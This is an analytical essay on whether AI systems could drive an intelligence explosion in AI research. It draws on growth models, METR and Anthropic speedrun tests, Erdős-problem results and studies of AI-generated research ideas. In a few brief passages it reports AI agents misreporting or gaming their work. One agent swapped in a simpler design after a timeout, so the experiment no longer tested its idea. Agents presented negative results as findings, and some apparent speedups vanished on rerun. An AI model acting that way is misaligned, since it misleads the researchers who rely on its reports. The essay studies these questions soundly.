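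By then there are too few people and too little money to test all the pairs. If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have covered only about 21 million tests. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by the ability to process potential ideas into usable form, not by the ability to generate them.

AI could relax that limit, but brute force is practical only for small combinations of techniques. Suppose a developer knows 1,000 training techniques and can test a combination in five minutes on one chip, about the length of Karpathy's test runs. With 10,000 chips, it could test every pair in about four hours and every group of three in two months, but every group of four would take about 40 years. A five-minute test is also weak evidence of how a combination would perform in a training run that lasts for months.

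AI might search more cleverly. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which AI helps researchers find more of what is already known, so that they can borrow solutions from other fields. Human contestants in the speedrun did this when they took a pattern of connections from a 2015 image-processing model, applied it to a language model and cut the training time by 8%. But Agrawal and his co-authors doubt that AI can keep up forever with the growing number of possible combinations. With 266 ideas, the number of combinations of any size is about equal to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

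Recombination is a good reason to think that AI systems that know only existing techniques could still make progress. But it doesn't show that AI can do without new ideas, because an untried combination is a new technique if it works, and finding it moves the frontier. In the two-stock model, the new technique adds to F, and testing it is part of the research effort.

### Techniques that wait for bigger computers

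Another reply is that known techniques can become more valuable as training runs grow, as the Transformer apparently did. According to Cunningham and colleagues, work by Gundlach and colleagues on pretraining shows gains of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models. If that is right, larger scale contributes the remaining factor of about 1.7 a year.

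The best case for growth without new ideas is that old techniques can keep yielding gains, with no obvious limit, as long as training runs keep growing. But that growth comes from buying more chips. If the stock of chips stays fixed, so does the size of the largest training run, and these gains stop. Using old techniques in larger training runs therefore can't produce self-sustaining acceleration unless AI also brings in the money or builds the factories for more chips.

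### Robots that can reach only the low apples

The two-stock model divides techniques into known and unknown. But many unknown techniques are easy to find, and an AI system that can't do deep research may still find them. Cunningham and Shetty describe this situation with a robot and a human picking apples from the same tree. Each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm. The robot is cheap but can reach only the lower branches, while the human can reach the whole tree:

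share of apples left = h × e^(−human work − robot work) + (1 − h) × e^(−human work)

Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and the amount of each kind of work is the money spent on it multiplied by how fast that money finds apples. Robot work doesn't appear in the second term because the robot can't reach the upper branches.

Suppose the tree has 1,000 apples, 400 of them low-hanging. Each month the human picks 10% of all the remaining apples. The robot costs the same per month and picks half of the remaining low-hanging apples.

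| Months of work | Picked by the human alone | Picked by the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 190 | 300 |
| 3 | 271 | 350 |
| 4 | 344 | 375 |
| 5 | 410 | 388 |

The robot's first month is worth about two months of human work. Two robot months are worth only about 3.4, and no amount of robot work is worth as much as five. So even if an agent is measured to do as much as a researcher does in a week, two agents, or two runs of the same agent, may not do two weeks' worth. The result also depends on who has already worked on the code. An agent looks much more impressive on code that only humans have optimised than on code that another agent has just worked through.

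With this tree, a sensible owner would use the robot for two months and then switch to the human, who would pick 70 apples in the third month, compared with the robot's 50. From then on, the human would pick 10% of the remaining apples each month, as before the robot arrived. The robot causes a one-time jump but doesn't change the rate of progress afterwards. A taller robot would cause another jump. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because developers release new models often and human discoveries create new work for agents.

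They thought that the agents of early 2026 could advance well-studied optimisation problems by about a week or about a month of professional work (they give both figures) before progress stalled. They call this a very loose reading of the evidence. The early AI contributions to the speedrun were small, which fits this view. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%, and another combined two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%. Newer models can presumably find harder improvements, but that alone doesn't tell us how many of these there are to find.

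In a second version of the model, the robot can also improve itself, because apples make it taller and so able to reach more apples. If each extra 10 cm of height brings 30 new apples within reach, and every 10 apples add 5 cm, the first 10 cm leads to another 15, then 22.5, and the growth speeds up. If there are only 12 apples in each 10 cm, the first 10 cm leads to another 6, then 3.6, and the robot stops after growing 25 cm in all. The outcome depends on how dense the apples are just above the robot's present reach. Improvement could therefore sustain itself for a while on fairly shallow discoveries, if there are enough of them. It would stop at the first bare stretch of trunk that the robot couldn't reach past, unless a human picked the apples above it.

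A forum post about the model, *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, points out that most models predicting a software intelligence explosion assume that AI can do all of the research. If today's agents can find only the easier improvements (the "low apples"), experiments with them will show diminishing returns even if a fully capable system would set off an explosion. This is a good reason not to read too much into the speedrun, but it also makes the prediction of an explosion hard to test early enough to be useful.

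Karthik Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant. In the model's self-improving version, each generation of agents picks every apple within its reach, regardless of the resources required. In reality, the agents compete for chips with each other and with paying customers, so a developer may leave many low apples unpicked.

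### Why a fast start can fade

AI is likely to help more with some parts of model development than with others, and this can produce the growth spurts mentioned earlier. Cunningham and colleagues show how with two algorithms that are both necessary and whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are their efficiencies, overall efficiency A follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each algorithm starts out costing 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the one with efficiency A₂.

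| Improvement in A₂ | Total cost | Overall gain | Effect of a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | none | 0.50% |
| 2-fold | 75 | 1.33-fold | 0.33% |
| 10-fold | 55 | 1.82-fold | 0.09% |
| 100-fold | 50.5 | 1.98-fold | 0.01% |

The overall gain can never exceed twofold. While A₂ is still low, the loop may be strong enough to cause a real acceleration, and a company that measured it then could correctly report one. But each later improvement in A₂ helps the AI system less in making the next one, so the acceleration ends unless AI also learns to improve A₁.

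The other cause of a spurt is a low ceiling, as in the earlier example of kernels. Several parts with low ceilings can still produce a large total gain if their gains multiply. Ten independent parts that can each double in efficiency give a 1,024-fold gain, equal to more than six years of threefold annual growth. If their costs add, as in the table, doubling the efficiency of all ten gives only a twofold gain.

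Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and least with new model designs. If so, progress on the easy parts will come early, and people will be tempted to assume it will continue at the same pace. Progress from known techniques is limited in a similar way, because A can't rise above F however quickly a developer adopts them.

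### Can quantity make up for originality?

The other claim is that AI does need new ideas, but that enough ordinary researchers will find them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that once AI matches the best human researchers, the combined research effort of AI systems will keep growing by many orders of magnitude. Developers would get more out of each chip and buy more chips, so they could run more copies of these systems.

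The research equation seems to support this, because it includes the number of researchers but not how original they are. Their average ability is part of the constant c. Treating average ability as constant does little harm when economists study a whole country, because twice as many researchers usually means about twice as many brilliant ones. It is less safe with AI, because a million copies of one model have the same talents and blind spots, and many of them may try the same thing. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, but economists estimated it from people, who differ from one another more than copies do.

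The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If each student were a thousandth as productive as Radford, for example, slightly more than a thousand students would be enough. Tadepalli, who gives this example, finds the implication implausible.

Students might still do better than that suggests if someone can check their work. Suppose a discovery takes five steps, and an expert has a 90% chance of getting each one right, while a student has a 10% chance. The expert makes the discovery 59% of the time, and a student working alone does so once in 100,000 tries. If nobody can tell whether a step is right until the end, matching the expert takes about 90,000 students. But if a reliable test shows who got each step right, and everyone continues from there, 22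 students are enough. If the students have no chance of getting one of the steps right, adding more students won't help.

Enough weaker researchers may always be able to match a better one, but the number needed can grow as problems get harder. Suppose the quality of students' ideas follows a bell curve, and an expert's ideas follow the same curve centred three standard deviations higher. If a useful idea must be at least six standard deviations above the students' average, about 1.4 million student ideas give the same chance of finding one as a single idea from the expert. If the easier ideas have run out and the threshold rises to eight, it takes about 460 million. An estimate of how many AI systems equal a good researcher on current problems could therefore be far too low for later, harder ones.

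More attempts from equally good researchers also help less in some fields than in others. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, treats each idea as a random draw and studies how the best one improves with more draws. Suppose researchers have tried a million ideas and AI lets them try a billion. If the share of ideas above any quality x is 1 ÷ x², very good ideas are fairly common and the best idea becomes about 32 times as good. If the share instead falls exponentially as x rises, the best idea becomes only about 50% better. In this second case, steady exponential growth requires a combinatorial explosion in the number of ideas people consider, most of which will be bad.

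Jones thinks the evidence favours the thin-tailed case, because the yearly numbers of patents and scientific papers have risen greatly without bringing faster growth. But patents and papers are a poor measure of valuable ideas, since people also file and publish to advance their careers. The calculation also assumes that AI systems draw ideas from the same distribution as people. Better AI systems would draw from a better one, and a small improvement in the average could help more than a thousandfold increase in attempts.

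The prediction in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also concerns AI that is as good as the best human researchers, so the right comparison is with many copies of Radford. Tadepalli's objection applies instead to the period before AI reaches that level, when developers can run huge numbers of systems that are worse than their best staff. Quantity should then help most with problems like kernel speed, where a test takes minutes. If a new model design shows its benefits only in a large training run, checking a thousand weak proposals would take a thousand such runs, or someone with good enough judgement to reject most of them untested.

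## Do AI systems produce new research ideas or carry out known ones?

AI systems have produced new results, most clearly in mathematics, where a program can check a proof. In AI research, they are good at running experiments that people have designed and at improving scores on measures that people have chosen. There is much less evidence that they can find worthwhile new research directions, and it comes from a few small studies, some of which used models that are now two years old.

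### The claim that language models only imitate

In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argued that language models are "cultural technologies" that, like writing, libraries and internet search, help people pass on existing knowledge. On their view, innovation means gaining new knowledge by acting on the world and seeing what happens, which a model trained only on text and images can't do. If this is right, such models could speed up the adoption of known techniques but would never add new ones.

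Yiu and her fellow psychologists tested this with household problems in which the usual tool was missing. For example, you have to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. You can choose a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but doesn't help; a plant pot, which looks nothing like a sleeve but would work; or a succulent. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and an early Claude, were almost as good as people at saying which objects go together, but much worse at choosing the useful one.

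Another test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right block or combination of blocks is on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with the machine. The language models struggled to infer it from a description of what the children had tried and what had happened.

This comparison isn't quite fair, because the children chose their own experiments and the models only read about them. Neither test measures innovation in the economist's sense. The experimenters already knew how the machine worked, so a child who figured it out discovered something new to her without adding to human knowledge. A model that fails at this will probably fail at harder discoveries too, but the tests don't show that directly.

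The models in these tests are also more than three years old. Many AI systems now write code, run it and look at the results, which gives them some of the contact with the world that Yiu and colleagues thought was missing. A discovery by such a system would show that AI can innovate, but not that imitating text is enough, since the system could also test its ideas.

### Repeating published work

A developer that wants to grow by adopting published techniques needs agents that can make them work. CORE-Bench tests part of this skill by having agents reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly maxed out the benchmark fifteen months later. But these agents start with the original code, so they skip much of the work of copying a technique.

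PaperBench is harder because agents have to write the code themselves. METR (2026) cites the benchmark's 2025 results as a case where agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. Those agents are now out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what the best agents can reproduce today.

The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce past records in the nanoGPT speedrun. The winning code is public, so a newer model may have been trained on it. METR ran into this problem when it started agents from an old record. A high score could mean that an agent can implement a technique from a description, or that it memorized the code. A company that only wants the technique may not care which, but memorized code won't help an agent develop a technique that nobody has written down yet.

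### Raising a score

The speedrun also shows how much progress can come from copying. In April, METR (2026) sorted the contest's 77 records by where each idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers and libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques made it another 3.0 times as fast, and techniques invented within the contest another 1.6 times. Measured in doublings of speed, the directly copied techniques supplied a little over half of the progress and the inventions about a seventh. These figures are rough because one person did the sorting with help from an AI model.

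Inventions became more common as the code improved. They made up only one of the first 20 records but a third of the later ones, as you would expect if contestants had used up the useful imports. METR later estimated that an invented change took about eight times as much effort as a copied one for each 1% gain in speed. Copying therefore had a much larger advantage over inventing here than in Mansfield's sample of physical products, where it cost 65% as much. However, METR relied on an AI model to judge effort and left out the work of the people who wrote the papers.

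By April, four records credited an AI agent alongside a human. All four imported or adapted existing ideas, and none introduced a deep one. METR points out that four recent human records picked at random might look much the same. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR then measured how far agents could get by themselves. It used the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents usually do better than people below that budget and worse above it. METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or costs $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and the AI model's estimates.

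METR gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and started them from the March 2026 record, a training time of 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their code. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, which gave it a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, which gave it a horizon of $2,300. For comparison, people had put roughly $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

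The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could get a 1% improvement for $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The speed-ups don't depend on this assumption, and they are small. METR says its set-up was inefficient, but doubts that a better one would have raised the maximum speed-up much.

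Most of what the agents tried was not very original. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, largely by combining a few settings in different ways. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the two best models' changes were good enough to accept but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". He rejected some that were tuned too closely to the exact target. A few changes were more original. For example, GPT-5.5 timed each training step and used the results to find a faster way of feeding data to the chips. METR believes the models knew nothing of later records, so these were modest but real discoveries.

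Anthropic reports far bigger gains on its own test. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

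Differences in the starting code partly explain why one test showed a 52-fold gain and another only 1.5%. Contestants had already spent almost two years improving the nanoGPT code, while Anthropic's code evidently had a lot of room for improvement. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on the starting code and doesn't carry over to real training. Much of the 52-fold gain probably came from applying known techniques quickly. That would be very valuable to a developer with a lot of neglected code, but a developer whose code is already good should expect a gain closer to METR's result.

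### New results in mathematics

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found existing papers that solved them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the database of Erdős problems, hadn't known about the papers and called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted the claim. Finding the papers was useful, but it was retrieval of existing knowledge, as Yiu and colleagues would have predicted.

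Their view has since become harder to defend, because AI has produced mathematical results that nobody had found before and that it therefore could not have copied. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats this as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. By August, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had produced ten more proofs. Thomas Bloom called these "big news" and rated them above the May result, though none had yet been peer reviewed. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that Astra solved or made substantial progress on problems that had been open for decades.

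Unlike a list of successes, the test described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how often AI fails. Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult open Erdős problems, and five models each got one attempt at every problem, with $300 and 72 hours for each. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none.

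Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with bigger budgets. The table counts all of its attempts, including the original run.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| The other 63 | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra solved two of the problems on every attempt and never solved most of the others. It seems able to solve some problems and not others, although two or three failures on a problem don't prove that Astra can't solve it. Trying again did help with three of the problems. The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, or about $44,000 each.

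Requiring proofs in Lean lowers the score. The unit distance proof is 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines long in Lean, so a model could have a correct idea but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Solving a quarter of a list of hard problems in about three months is very fast. But AI companies have disclosed little about how they get such results, so we don't know how many attempts or how much computing this took.

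So the general claim that AI systems can't innovate is wrong, but it is less clear what their work in mathematics shows about AI research. Mathematics gives them two advantages that much of AI research lacks. A checker can test each proof, so a system can make many attempts and throw away the failures, and somebody has already picked a question worth answering.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

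Even experts find it difficult to judge a research idea before anyone has tried it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to write one proposal each on better ways to prompt language models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Another model rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.6 for novelty and the human ones 4.8.

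The human proposals may not have been the researchers' best work. Most of the researchers came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they rated it around the middle of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups and compared which proposals each ranked near the top or bottom, the groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

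The follow-up study is more informative because people carried out the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human or an AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
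|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, by a statistically significant margin. The study shows that the AI ideas sounded better than they were, but not that they were worse than the human ideas, because the final gap isn't statistically significant when each idea counts once. A developer who has AI generate a large number of proposals therefore can't pick the good ones just by reading them.

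AI systems may also produce fewer different ideas than the size of their output suggests. In the first study, the model wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct and the rest were close repeats. The share of repeats rose as the model went on, even though its instructions listed the earlier titles as ones to avoid. This is direct evidence for the earlier worry that a million copies of one model would share blind spots. Still, 200 ideas is more than most people could produce on one topic, and the number depends on how similar two ideas have to be to count as the same.

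AI reviewers weren't much help in sorting the ideas, and the best one in the first study agreed with the human scores 53% of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in mid-2024, and today's models may be better at generating and judging ideas.

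### Whole research projects

Other researchers have let AI systems run a project from start to finish. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a model produce ideas by combining pairs of published papers. They chose four ideas, with advice from the papers' authors, and gave the ideas to AI agents. Three of the projects failed. The fourth found that a method for detecting made-up answers often missed attempts to get around a model's safety training. Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper, one of 48 chosen from 254 valid submissions.

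The failures often looked like too much imitation. In one project, the agent was supposed to combine an existing planning method with an existing world model, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. When training timed out after 1% of the steps, the agent replaced the design with a simpler standard one, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. Agents also kept using old software from their training data after being told to look up the latest version.

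Trehan and Chopra cite a similar observation by two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro too confident in existing methods when they used it on Erdős problems. This did not surprise them, because mathematicians rarely publish explanations of why an obvious approach fails. A model trained on published work therefore learns mostly from successes. Agents that run their own experiments could also learn from unpublished failures, but only if they detect them.

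One accepted paper is weak evidence. In two tests at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, different committees reviewed the same papers, and the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the successes. They therefore gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers by human researchers and asked those researchers to grade the results.

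An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for chips for each question. It did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both of its papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

A lack of ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agents proposed research directions similar to those the human authors had taken, and one of the papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But the agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, treated the negative results as findings, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs of Opus 4.8 ended with more than half of the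 model budget unspent.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The tests were also run before GPT-6 Astra was released. But Kirgis and colleagues are probably right that these two papers would have failed even with blind grading, since both broke the conferences' formatting rules and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance.

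Agents did much better on an Anthropic project that had a numerical score. The project tested whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic reports that two researchers reached 23% in about a week, while a group of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

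The agents did more than carry out instructions, since they came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment. But people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic calls the project open-ended, while Kirgis and colleagues class it with the automatically scored tasks. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents were free to try anything and, unlike the agents that wrote the two rejected papers, could always tell whether it had worked.

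### Deciding what to try next

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. In records of its researchers working with Claude, it found 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions were rated better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

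Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own model as the judge. For the 64% figure, it picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so even a mediocre adviser should often have done better. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between good and bad choices, a model with those two rates would do better than the researcher about 42% of the time.

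Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to give up. It suggests that this "research taste" may be another skill that models are bad at for a while and then learn, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months fits that suggestion. But a model could improve on those moments just by getting better at spotting other people's mistakes, and Anthropic gives no trend for the moments when the researcher was right.

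## What happens when AI does only part of the research?

The calculations so far mostly cover the case where AI does all of the research, but today's systems are much better at some research tasks than at others. As long as people have to do part of the work, that part limits overall progress. Progress can still accelerate if the human part shrinks quickly enough, AI labour keeps getting cheaper and the company has enough chips for its experiments.

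### Research as a set of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, and people don't buy much more of them. Growth then depends increasingly on work that is essential but hard to improve.

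They applied the same idea to research. Finding a new technique involves many tasks, such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. People can do all of these tasks, and machines can do some of them. Doing more of one task has limited value without doing more of the others, so the slowest tasks limit overall progress. As machines take over more tasks, the same number of researchers can concentrate on the fewer that remain.

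A single round of automation has only a level effect. If a laboratory automates half of its tasks and then stops, its researchers get a one-time doubling of the time they can spend on each remaining task. If ideas keep getting harder to find, growth eventually returns to its old rate.

If the laboratory instead automates 10% of the remaining tasks every year, its researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. This works like hiring more researchers each year, so even a fixed staff can keep growth steady. Growth doesn't accelerate, because in this version of the model the pace of automation doesn't depend on how good the technology already is. When Aghion and colleagues let machines do every research task, technology goes to infinity in finite time. They also mention that if some research still needs people, AI could slow growth or even end it by helping firms take business from one another,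 which would discourage firms from paying for that research.

Later models differ on how partial automation affects growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts two of them. In one, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, weak links hold back growth even as AI automates both production and research. In the other, by Tom Davidson and co-authors, growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites the Davidson result as indirect evidence that a few tasks that resist automation need not prevent an explosion, though that model automates hardware research as well as software research.

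### How much can the last tenth hold back?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's formula), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input gets 1% cheaper relative to another, a company minimizing its costs uses about σ% more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have a σ of 0, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. When σ is between 0 and 1, extra work on one task helps, but the scarce task still limits how high total output can go. That limit disappears when σ is 1 or more.

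Suppose a company has 100 researchers and 100 equally important tasks, with one researcher on each. AI then learns to do 90 of the tasks in unlimited amounts. The researchers move to the other ten tasks, ten people on each, so those tasks go ten times as fast.

If σ is 0, total output depends on the slowest task, so it rises 10-fold. If σ is 0.5, output behaves as if the company did the tasks one after another. At first they took 100 days in total, one day each. Now 90 of them take no time and the other ten take a tenth of a day each. That is one day in all, so output rises 100-fold. The general formula is

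highest possible output = original output × (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.61, the exponent is about 2.56 and the ceiling is about 370-fold.

All of these ceilings hold only if every researcher can do every task. But someone who has spent years speeding up code may be bad at choosing research directions. If nobody can switch tasks, the ceilings are a tenth as high.

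| σ | Ceiling if researchers move to the last 10% of tasks | Ceiling if nobody can switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10-fold | no gain |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.61 | 370-fold | 37-fold |

The ceiling also rises steeply as the human share shrinks. With σ at 0.5, it is 100-fold when AI automates 90% of tasks, 400-fold at 95%, and 10,000-fold at 99%. A forecaster who can't tell whether AI will automate 90% or 99% of tasks is therefore uncertain about the ceiling by a factor of 100.

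### Better machines or more tasks?

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, separates three factors that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back overall progress. He imagines a laboratory with a fixed budget to spend on people or machines. In his main example, machines do half of the tasks and initially take a third of the budget, and the bottlenecks are as strong as when σ is 0.5.

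| What changes | Speed of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks | 2.25 times |
| The same, but only half of the machines' tasks benefit | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over every human task but get no better | 2.25 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 50% of human tasks | 9 times |
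| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

The last figure is higher than the 100-fold in the earlier example because Jones's laboratory already had machines. Once those machines are infinitely productive, they no longer limit the research, and the third of the budget that paid for them can go to people.

In this example, a tenfold speed-up is impossible until AI takes over slightly more than half of people's tasks. If it takes over 60%, machines also have to become about 100 times as productive. If it takes over 80%, they have to become about ten times as productive. So even many highly capable AIs may achieve fairly little in a field where most of the work has to happen in a laboratory. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

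His best evidence for strong bottlenecks comes from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. Across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, the median estimate corresponded to a σ of about 0.5. But the study compared teams of people with different abilities, and machines may complement people differently from the way people complement each other.

Jones also notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because arithmetic may be only a small part of economics. If it were 5% of the work, a million-fold improvement in arithmetic would only double output, even with σ at 1.

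Automation can also create new work for people, as new tools can in particle physics. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that people still do a large share of the important tasks in that field, despite huge advances in computing. The same might happen in AI research if, for example, people had to spend more time checking what their agents had done.

### Two conditions for an explosion

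Aghion and colleagues take the pace of automation as given. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, makes that pace depend on AI progress. It separates capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. It holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed.

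To see why both matter, suppose σ is 0.5 and the human staff supply 1 unit of labour, which produces 1 unit of research without AI. The table shows research output for different amounts of AI labour, measured in the same units as human labour, and different shares of tasks that AI can do.

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
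| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour, from 10 units to 1,000, raises output by only about 10%. With only 10 units of AI labour, it makes no difference whether AI can do 90% or 99% of the tasks, because the same AI labour is spread over more work. AI and people together supply 11 units of labour, and total output can't exceed that.

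Tadepalli uses the research equation from the earlier sections, with the same exponents λ and β, but A now stands for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% (eta) and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ% (mu). An explosion then requires

efficiency condition: λ × η > β

capability condition: λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

Efficiency determines how many AI workers the chips can run, so the efficiency condition requires the AI workforce to grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. This is the earlier condition that r is above 1, applied to the compute needed to run AI. The capability condition requires the ceiling set by the human tasks to rise fast enough too. A lower σ makes this second condition harder to meet.

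If only the efficiency condition holds, AI workers multiply, but they eventually have to wait for people, and growth fades. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do nearly everything, but the AI workforce grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of research. Growth is limited by whichever of the two improves more slowly, so extra progress on the other can't make up for it. AI never does every task in this model, but an explosion is still possible because the share of tasks left to people can keep shrinking.

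### Are both conditions met?

Dividing one side of each condition by the other gives a return to research. Like r, this return is measured in doublings and has to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, which is 1.33 doublings. Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year after late 2022, or 1.24 doublings. The return for efficiency is therefore 1.33 ÷ 1.24, or 1.07.

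Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its own work into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it released only totals. Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about 2.8 doublings a year. He attributes 46% of this growth, or 1.28 doublings a year, to better software.

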